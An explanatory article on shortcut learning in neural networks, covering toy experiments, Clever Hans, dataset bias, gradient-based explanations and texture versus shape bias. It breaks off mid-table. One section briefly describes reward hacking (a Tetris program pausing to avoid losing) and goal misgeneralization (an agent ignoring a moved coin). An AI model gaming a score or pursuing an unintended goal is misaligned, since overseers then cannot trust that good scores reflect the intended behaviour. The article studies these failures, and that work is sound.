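# Shortcut learning in neural networks and game-playing agents

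## Shortcuts, intended solutions and the tests that separate them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained system to succeed by using a rule that its makers did not intend. The rule works on the training data, and usually on new data of the same kind, so the system looks competent. It fails when conditions change in a way that the intended rule would have survived. For example, an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass under them fails on a photo of a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered many such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Different research communities had studied these failures under different names, and the paper argued that they share one structure.

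### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In supervised training, people supply examples with the right answers, called labels, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. The parameters start out random. The network computes an answer for an example, a loss function measures how far that answer is from the label, and an optimizer shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. After many repetitions, the average loss is small. The goal of training is to find a function f that makes E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] small, where X is an input, Y its label, ℓ the loss and E the average over the distribution the examples come from. For a given set of labeled examples, the loss depends only on the outputs of f, so two functions with the same outputs have the same loss even if they depend on different properties of the input.

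Developers then test the trained model on examples they held back. They usually split the data at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. This is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent with rewards instead of labels. The agent, such as a program that plays a video game, receives an observation (the pixels on the screen) and chooses an action (a button press). The game then returns the next observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game played until it is won or lost. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. The agent is never told which action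 was correct, so it can learn what the designers want only from the reward and the situations it encounters in training.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small experiment in which the unintended rule is easy to see. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and shows a single star or moon. The training set has 2,000 of each. Stars always appear in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and moons in the top left or bottom right.

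At least three rules sort these images without error: by shape, by location, or by number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A feature is any property of the input that a system can use. Most people would sort the pictures by shape, which makes shape the core feature, meaning the one that belongs to the intended solution. Location and pixel count are spurious features, which predict the answer in the training data but are not part of the task. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, stresses that location and shape are equally valid under this training setup, so there is no reason to expect a network to settle on shape.

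The researchers trained two networks on the images. The first was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. The second was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters everywhere on the canvas. In this design, it also averages the filters' responses over all positions before it produces an answer. Both networks reached 100% on the training images. The researchers then tested them on 2,000 new images in which either shape could appear anywhere. The convolutional network still scored 100%, but the fully connected one fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

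That figure is about what a pure location rule would produce. When stars can land anywhere, roughly half of them land in the old star quarters, and a network that goes by location gets only those right. A fully connected network can easily represent this rule because each pixel has its own weight. White pixels in two quarters can count toward "star" and white pixels in the other two toward "moon". Averaging over positions discards most of the information this rule needs. Both networks had the same data, so the difference came from their architecture. Architecture is one part of inductive bias, which is everything in the architecture, data, loss and optimizer that makes some solutions easier to learn than others.

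An o.o.d. test can rule out only the shortcuts that it disrupts. The convolutional network's perfect score rules out location, but the moons in the test images were still smaller than the stars, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. Geirhos and colleagues note that randomizing the size of the objects would expose a pixel counter, but they report no such test. Whether the second network learned shape or a different shortcut therefore remains open.

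### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues use this example to build a taxonomy of four classes, each contained in the one before: all possible rules, the rules that solve the training data, the rules that also solve an i.i.d. test, and the intended solution. Each example in the table belongs to the class it is listed under but not to the next one down.

| Class | Example | Training images | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test |
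|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Training solutions | A lookup table of the training images | Solves | Fails | Fails |
| i.i.d. test solutions | Location | Solves | Solves | Fails |
| Intended solution | Shape | Solves | Solves | Solves |

The lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting. An overfitted rule depends on accidents of the training examples, and an ordinary held-out test detects it because new examples lack those accidents. A shortcut depends on a real regularity in the source of the data, so new images from that source have it too. Collecting more of them therefore helps prevent overfitting but, in this example, does nothing against the location rule.

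A larger i.i.d. test does not help either. Telling location from shape requires an image on which the two rules give different answers, such as a star in a moon quarter, and the training distribution contains none. Two rules that agree on every input the distribution can produce have the same expected score on it, however many images are tested. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example without images, in which a learner must decide whether two points lie on the same cycle of a network, exactly half the cycle's length apart. If the simpler question "are the two points connected?" has the same answer on every training input, the training data cannot distinguish the two rules, and a learner that favors short rules will learn the simpler one.

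Outside toy problems, the cue is rarely perfect. If 95 in 100 cows stand on grass, an i.i.d. test set will include some that don't, and a model that relies on grass will lose points on them. The average score hardly changes, so it conceals the shortcut. Someone who has recorded the background of each picture can score the exceptions separately, but this helps only if they already suspect the right cue.

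In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On the ordinary i.i.d. test, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. Other changes, such as altered brightness, produced much less variation between copies. The experiment shows that networks with the same data and architecture can have nearly equal i.i.d. scores but learn rules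 that behave differently on other inputs. It does not identify the rule that any one copy used, so it does not demonstrate a specific shortcut.

### Rats, a horse and twelve datasets

Shortcut learning predates neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the color of its walls, even though rats have poor color vision. The rats were using the smell of the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colors apart vanished once the experimenters controlled for odor. The story is a good illustration but poor evidence, because its source is a personal communication from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019.

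Clever Hans is much better documented. Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught it to read, spell and calculate, giving its answers by tapping a hoof. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst began to test the horse with questions whose answers nobody present knew. In *Clever Hans*, he reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when the questioner did not. For addition, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only the horse could know the sum. It got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. Tests with large blinders showed that the horse relied on sight, since it answered 89% correctly with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of sight. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners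 made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

In machine learning terms, Pfungst broke the link between a spurious feature and the answer while keeping the task the same. Such a test can miss a system's dependence on a cue if it removes the cue only partly. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials with these Pfungst could not be sure whether the horse had peered around the edge. The horse answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who assumed it could not see in those trials would have concluded that it needed no visual signs, and Pfungst thinks that several observers had made this mistake.

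Computer vision researchers used the term "dataset bias" before "shortcut" came into use. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier, not a neural network, to identify which of twelve popular image collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. The average score fell from 53.4% on the training collection to 27.5% on the others, though the relative loss ranged from 7% for one collection to 73% for another. Some of that loss may be because certain collections are harder.

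Larger and more varied collections did not remove the signature. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three modern datasets, two of them gathered from across the web. A neural network reached 84.7% accuracy on new images, against 33.3% for chance. As a control, they replaced the datasets with random samples from a single dataset. The network then learned no pattern that carried over to new images, as one would expect if the signatures in the main experiment were real. The naming game shows that images contain cues to their source, but not that a network trained to recognize objects uses those cues.

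### Who decides what was intended

In every case so far, somebody had to say what the right rule was. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers of the stars and moons dataset had wanted to detect which quarter of the image was occupied, they would have judged the fully connected network a success and the convolutional one a failure on the same data.

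Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 research papers decide that a correlation is spurious. Only 12 used the standard statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal. The others asked whether the correlation holds on new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether relying on it does harm (80) or whether a human would use it (53), and some papers applied more than one of these criteria. The criteria can conflict. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious to a statistician, but it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang also object that researchers who appeal to new data seldom specify which data they mean. Every correlation fails under some conceivable distribution,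 so if a correlation had to hold under all of them, every correlation would count as spurious.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut learning, and the choice of definition affects which cases count as shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a spurious feature to carry information about the answer during training that the core feature lacks. By that definition, the stars-and-moons images, the best-known toy example of a shortcut, contain no spurious feature, because shape alone determines the answer and location adds no information.

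The objection is sound, but its consequences are limited. A rule is a shortcut only relative to an intended rule and a stated change of conditions, both of which people choose. Once they have chosen, researchers can test whether a given network fails under that change, as they did with the horse. The objection does rule out finding shortcuts by inspecting a dataset with no task in mind.

### Wrong cue, wrong goal, wrong score

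Writers often treat three failures with different causes as one. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, discuss badly designed rewards as a form of shortcut learning. Their lead example is a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, but that program was neither a neural network nor trained by reinforcement learning.

In the first failure, the system relies on a spurious feature of its input, as the fully connected network relied on location.

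The second is learning the wrong goal, or goal misgeneralization. The reward is correct, but in a new setting the agent keeps its skills and uses them to pursue a different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from several other domains.

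The third is reward hacking, in which the system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

A wrong score is the easiest of these to identify because the agent already behaves badly in training, and anyone who watches the agent instead of the score can see it. With a wrong cue or a wrong goal, the agent can behave faultlessly until conditions change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes a wrong score, where the specification is incorrect, from a wrong goal, where the specification leaves open several goals that differ only on new data.

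The line between following the wrong cue and pursuing the wrong goal is less sharp. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) considers robots that receive a spoken or written instruction in scenes where an irrelevant visual cue always accompanies a particular task. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another. A robot that carries out the cue's task has followed the wrong cue, but it is also competently doing the wrong task, which is a different failure from fumbling. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference between these two failures matters in practice. If an agent plans with an internal model of its surroundings, a more accurate model should make it fumble less. But if the agent is planning toward the wrong goal, a more accurate model can make matters worse by helping it reach that goal.

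## Why training settles on the easier feature

The two stars-and-moons networks differed in architecture, but much of a network's inductive bias comes from gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting its parameters. The gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and further where the slope is steeper. Early in training, the network therefore learns a feature faster if it strongly affects the loss, whether or not the feature belongs to the task.

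### A model with two weights

A model with only two parameters shows the effect. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two inputs: a core feature equal to y and a spurious feature equal to 5y. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, w·x, and answers with the sign of the score. Training lowers the logistic loss, the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use:

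log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The quantity y w·x is the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and the loss falls toward zero as it grows. Each example pushes the weights by an amount proportional to

y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

This is the negative gradient, and the gradients below use the same sign convention. Because of the denominator, an example contributes almost its full amount when the model gets it badly wrong and almost nothing when the model gets it right by a wide margin.

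Both weights start at zero. Since y x is (1, 5) for every example, the first gradient is 0.5 for the core weight and 2.5 for the spurious weight, and all later gradients keep this 1 to 5 ratio. When the core weight is a, the spurious weight is 5a, so the core feature contributes ay to the score and the spurious feature contributes 25ay. The model scores 100% on the training data and on any i.i.d. test, but its prediction follows the sign of the spurious feature. Randomizing that sign lowers accuracy to 50%, and reversing it lowers accuracy to 0%.

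Both features predict the label perfectly, so the model relies more on the spurious one only because its scale is larger. If the spurious feature had been 0.2y, it would have contributed a twenty-fifth as much as the core feature, and the model would still have predicted correctly after the reversal.

Now suppose that in 5% of the training examples the spurious feature is −5y, like the few cows that do not stand on grass. The first gradients are 0.5 (core) and 2.25 (spurious). After one step of size 0.4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.9. An ordinary example has a margin of 4.7 and an exception has a margin of −4.3, so accuracy is 95% and the model misclassifies every exception. The core gradient has dropped to about 0.058. The ordinary examples' contribution to it has fallen from 0.475 to about 0.009, because the spurious feature already gives the right answer for them.

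In this model, the exceptions push the core weight up and the spurious weight down, and after about 60 steps the model gets every example right. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyzes the same kind of model for any strength of correlation. In the limit of endless training, the model uses the core feature alone, but it approaches that limit very slowly. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. A stronger correlation makes the ratio larger at any given time.

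To look for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which a spurious feature matched the label in half the images and didn't match it in the other half. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

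### Memorizing the exceptions

The two-weight model recovers because it can get the exceptions right only by raising the core weight relative to the spurious one. A large network can instead memorize the answer to each exception from its accidental details. The loss then falls to nearly zero, so little gradient remains to strengthen the core feature, and the network still relies on the shortcut for new examples.

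*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training can settle on the easier feature even in a linear model. In its experiment, the core feature equals the label y, the spurious feature equals 10y in about 90% of the training examples and −10y in the rest, and another 298 inputs contain only noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly but scored under 40% on a test set in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data, although the training loss had fallen to around a billionth.

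When a straight boundary can separate the classes, many solutions make no training errors. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges toward the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the spurious feature is large, a small weight on it is enough for the ordinary examples, and weights on the noise inputs can fit the exceptions. Weights built from the exceptions' own noise raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of inputs, d, but change the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that if d is large enough, the spurious feature is large enough and the exceptions are few enough, the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one. Training with a loss that discourages large margins brought the model to nearly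 perfect test accuracy, which supports their explanation.

The experiment shows that this kind of failure can occur without overparameterization, which researchers often blame for it. The model had 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, and a model is overparameterized only when it has more parameters than examples. The theorem's result depends on the number of inputs relative to the number of exceptions. Extra parameters probably make memorizing easier in a neural network too, but the theorem covers only linear models.

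Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without separate noise inputs. They found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits by shape grow with the number of images, perhaps because larger sets contain more odd cases. Few images are exceptions to a cue, so small weights on the shape features can separate them. The max-margin solution keeps its weights small by using the cue for the majority and shape for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. A spurious feature with values +1 or −1 then gets a weight of at least 1 − 2√r. If r is below 1/16, that weight exceeds one half, and reversing the cue misclassifies an image that had a margin of 1.

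Both explanations involve the max-margin solution, but they identify different causes of the problem. Puli and colleagues also object that a nonzero weight on a spurious feature need not do much harm, and they give an example where such a model still scores 100% on the shifted test.

### When one feature starves another

The sharp drop in the core gradient in the two-weight example is a small case of gradient starvation. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term for a situation in which frequent features reduce the gradient for rarer ones, so that the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea more general. In their definition, feature i starves feature j if

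dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

Here s_i is the strength of feature i, or how much it affects the untrained network's outputs in line with the labels, and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j. In words, strengthening one feature makes the trained network respond less to the other. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are coupled, meaning they occur in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with its parameters. This last assumption is the neural tangent kernel approximation, which much of the theory in this area uses.

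In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the crescents, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate, with a boundary that ran very close to the points. Longer training, another optimizer and several standard regularizers did not restore the curved boundary.

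Their best-known test is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on a test set where the link between color and label was reversed. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so digit shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, while color predicts it 85% of the time in the combined training data. Any learner trained for accuracy would rely on color, with or without starvation. The training score suggests memorization, since no rule that uses only color and shape could exceed 85%.

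Photographs of celebrities make a better test, because hair color is visible and determines whether the label should be "blond". Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and its accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on the worst group with ordinary training after tuning the step size and the penalty on large weights. Their result varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on these settings.

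Puli and colleagues doubt that starvation is the right theory. In their linear example, one of the theory's assumptions fails, but the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from the theory still works. Puli and colleagues argue that the penalty works because it evens out the margins. The gradient does fall, as follows directly from the formula for the logistic loss. The disagreement is over whether this explains where training ends up as well as what the model learns first.

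Gradient starvation can also help when the dominant feature remains reliable on new data, because a network that never learns the weaker features has less opportunity to overfit.

### Simplicity bias

The spurious feature in the two-weight model had an advantage because it was large. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a different advantage, which is needing a simpler boundary. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative examples have low values. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

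Researchers built a dataset with 50 inputs, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One input needed a single threshold to separate the classes, and the other 49 needed four each. To find out which inputs a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across examples. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple input. Shuffling all the complex ones changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with 249 complex inputs and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Networks trained without the simple input learned the complex ones and scored 100%, so they had the capacity to use them.

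In another experiment, the simple input predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex input, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks again used only the simple input and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, higher than the simple input alone allows, so they seem to have memorized most of the exceptions instead of using the complex inputs.

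The researchers also stacked images of the digits 0 and 1 on photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Four modern image networks used only the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. The claim that digits are simpler rests on intuition here, because nobody counted the pieces of the decision boundary. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work had to use partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

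Simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation. In the linear experiment by Puli and colleagues, the core and spurious features are equally simple, since each needs only one cut, yet the model still relies on the less predictive one. They add that a bias toward learning simple features first does not explain why a network fails to learn better ones later.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that these examples mix: predictivity, which is how often a feature gives the right label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They controlled availability by amplifying a feature, as the factor of 5 does in the two-weight model, and by passing it through random nonlinear layers that the model would have to undo.

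Relying partly on a less predictive feature can be statistically correct, because the feature may add information. Shortcut bias was therefore measured as a model's reliance on the shortcut feature minus that of the best possible classifier, on a scale from −1 to +1. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was right at most as often. When the two were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favored it even though it was less predictive. In one such case the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

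A rule derived for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs) is that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is how far apart it places the two classes. By this rule, a feature that is right 85% of the time has more influence than one that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is about 1.24 times as great. The derivation uses several approximations, so this figure is only a rough guide to real networks.

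Hermann and colleagues also find that linear models are nearly unbiased, which seems to contradict the two-weight example and the work of Puli and colleagues. The difference is probably in the data. In their experiments, the two classes overlap and the inputs contain no extra noise that a linear model could use to memorize the exceptions. Some errors therefore remain, and training keeps correcting the weights until the amplified feature loses its initial advantage. When the features always agree, or when noise allows memorization, the loss can fall nearly to zero before that correction happens, so even a linear model can remain biased.

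Area is one source of availability in images. Hermann and colleagues generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colors each predicted the label, and an image network favored the larger shape even when it was less predictive. But a cue can also be tiny. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same color and position for every image in a class. They then tested the trained networks on unaltered images, where guessing would score 10%.

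| Network | Trained on original images | Trained with one pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional) | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| CVT-7-4 (transformer) | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 94.10% | 11.45% |

The change did not destroy the original information, since a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images scored 99.52% on the altered ones. When Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels onto images of other classes, a network trained on the altered images predicted the class associated with the pixel 72% of the time. They had chosen each pixel by searching for the position and color that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images of the class. A single pixel can be highly available if it stands out and never varies, so area is not a general measure of availability.

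### Training as a contest between examples

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models the training examples as players in a game. An example's strategy is whether its gradient mainly strengthens a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the resulting drop in that example's loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. The paper proves that the examples end up with the shortcut strategy when every step uses the whole dataset, but with the core strategy when each step uses a small random batch, as is usual in practice.

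The proofs assume that the two parts of the network already exist and are separate, and they set several conditions on how strongly each has been trained. The experimental support is limited. On a version of Colored MNIST, networks trained on small batches scored 98.06% on an i.i.d. test, and those trained on the whole dataset at once scored 97.10%. The examples' gradients grouped by digit after small-batch training and by color after whole-dataset training. The result also conflicts with that of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored every complex feature even though they were trained on small batches. Random batches may weaken a shortcut in some settings, but they do not reliably remove it.

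The paper also gives a formal definition of a shortcut feature. It compares two features, α and β, using pairs of inputs on which they conflict. In some pairs the inputs differ in α but share β, and in others they share α but differ in β. For each kind of pair, let S be how often the model gives both inputs the same answer minus how often they truly have the same label. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if

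S_α < S_β

where S_α comes from the pairs that differ in α. Suppose α is color and β is digit class. A model that goes by color gives different answers to a red 3 and a green 3, which lowers S_α. It gives the same answer to a red 3 and a red 8, which raises S_β. Half the difference, (S_β − S_α)/2, is the shortcut bias.

The paper describes shortcuts as easy to learn, but this definition is based only on the trained model's errors, not on ease of learning. It leads to a theorem that every imperfect model has a shortcut, provided the model gets some answers right and a core feature exists. The proof uses the model's own answers as the shortcut feature. Random mistakes would therefore count as a shortcut, so the theorem is little evidence of whether models depend on cues such as color.

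### Is it always the easiest solution?

A common summary of this research, that networks always learn the easiest possible solution, can be tested only with a measure of ease that does not depend on what the network went on to learn. If the only evidence that a solution was easy is that a network learned it, the summary cannot be wrong and predicts nothing.

| Study | What counts as easy | Independent of what the network learns? |
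|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | A boundary with fewer straight pieces | Yes, in the artificial data |
| Hermann and colleagues | More amplification, fewer layers to undo | Yes, in the artificial data |
| Puli and colleagues | A larger input value | Yes |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Smaller weights needed to fit the examples | Yes, from a separate fit |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | A larger effect on the untrained network | Yes, but mixed with predictivity |
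| Wu and colleagues | Less movement of the parameters in training | Partly |
| *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* | No measure of ease in its definition | No |

Wu and colleagues measured how far the parameters had moved from their starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%. The distance was much smaller with the altered pixels. This distance is measured from the training run it is supposed to explain, although it does not refer to the pixel directly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises as a cue becomes more strongly correlated with the label, so the measure does not separate how easy a cue is to learn from how well it predicts the label. When a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can also miss those that the network learns later.

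Networks do not always settle on the easier feature when ease is measured independently. Shah and colleagues came closest to showing that they do, using data designed to contain one feature much simpler than the rest. Hermann and colleagues found that networks favored a more available but less predictive feature only if its advantage in availability was large enough. On the Colored MNIST data in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning*, where digit shape determines the label, the network learned color first but later relied mainly on the digit. The two-weight model with exceptions also learns the easier feature first and later relies mainly on the other.

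Circular reasoning is harder to avoid with natural photographs, because nobody sets the availability of a feature in advance. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained to classify birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and inferred that the background was more available than the bird. That inference would be circular on its own, but they then tested it by shrinking the background or removing its color. After these changes, the networks correctly classified more of the birds whose backgrounds pointed to the wrong answer.

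## Texture, background and shape in object recognition

Most animals turn up in only a few kinds of places, so a network can often guess the animal from the scene. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three pictures of cows to a commercial image-labeling service. It labeled the cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the other two pictures, which showed cows on beaches, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

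The main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed, motion-triggered cameras, so every picture from one camera has the same background. A network trained on pictures from some of the cameras misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras and 41.04% of pictures from cameras elsewhere. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removed most of the background, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so background explains only part of the failure. Lighting, camera angle and distance also differ between locations.

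In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds to isolate the background's effect. Networks classified images well above chance from the background alone. When the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the objects they could otherwise recognize. Ordinary mismatched backgrounds caused far fewer errors. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

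A classifier can reasonably use the background to help identify an object. A brown blur in a pasture is probably a cow, and a person would guess the same. The classifier relies too heavily on the background when it fails to recognize a clearly visible cow because the cow is on a beach.

### A cat with elephant skin

Texture is harder to separate from an object than background is, because it covers the object itself. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) separated texture from shape in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a study of convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They made cue-conflict images with style transfer, an algorithm that gives one photograph the fine surface patterns of another while keeping the first photograph's outlines and layout. In the best-known example, ResNet-50, a standard network, classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as an Indian elephant.

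The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one category. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. Any other answer drops out. People had a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. Three other CNNs scored between 17% and 43%.

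In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that networks rely on texture because it is more available, in the sense used in the previous section. Far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its boundary, and a network's first layers detect small local features.

Networks with the same architecture can prefer texture or shape, depending on the images they are trained on. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of about 81%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) got networks to choose shape most of the time with milder changes, such as cropping the training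 images less aggressively and adding blur, noise and color distortion.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it does not measure how well a network recognizes objects. A network that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers to 100 images scores 80%, and so does one that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 answers that match neither.

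A forced choice also measures which cue a network prefers, which is different from how much it relies on each cue. Suppose a network can recognize 90% of objects from shape alone and 90% from texture alone. If it responds slightly more strongly to texture on every conflict image, its shape bias is 0%, even though removing texture from ordinary photographs would reduce its accuracy only slightly. To measure reliance on a cue, researchers have to weaken that cue and see how much accuracy falls.

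*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) combines both kinds of test. Each image has an object label y and a texture label t. On conflict images, the paper reports how often the model f answers with the object, P[f(x) = y], separately from how often it answers with the texture, P[f(x) = t]. It then tests the model on images where either the texture or the object is weakened. A model that can use either cue might perform like a texture-only model on the conflict images, but the texture-only model would fail once the texture was gone.

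The images themselves may also have tilted the 2019 result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections:

- The "texture" carried over color and pieces of outline from the second object, so a texture answer might be a response to either of those.
- Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object. CNNs pool evidence from the whole image, which gave the texture class more signal.
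- People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them toward shape.

The last objection could account for some of the human preference, but it would have to be a very strong nudge to produce 95.9%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a suppression test, which damaged one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories like those used before. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of parts, by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to grayscale removed color. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from an alphabetical list of names.

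The table gives accuracy on the damaged images as a share of accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but were trained differently. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. CLIP is a transformer trained on images paired with captions.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
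|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
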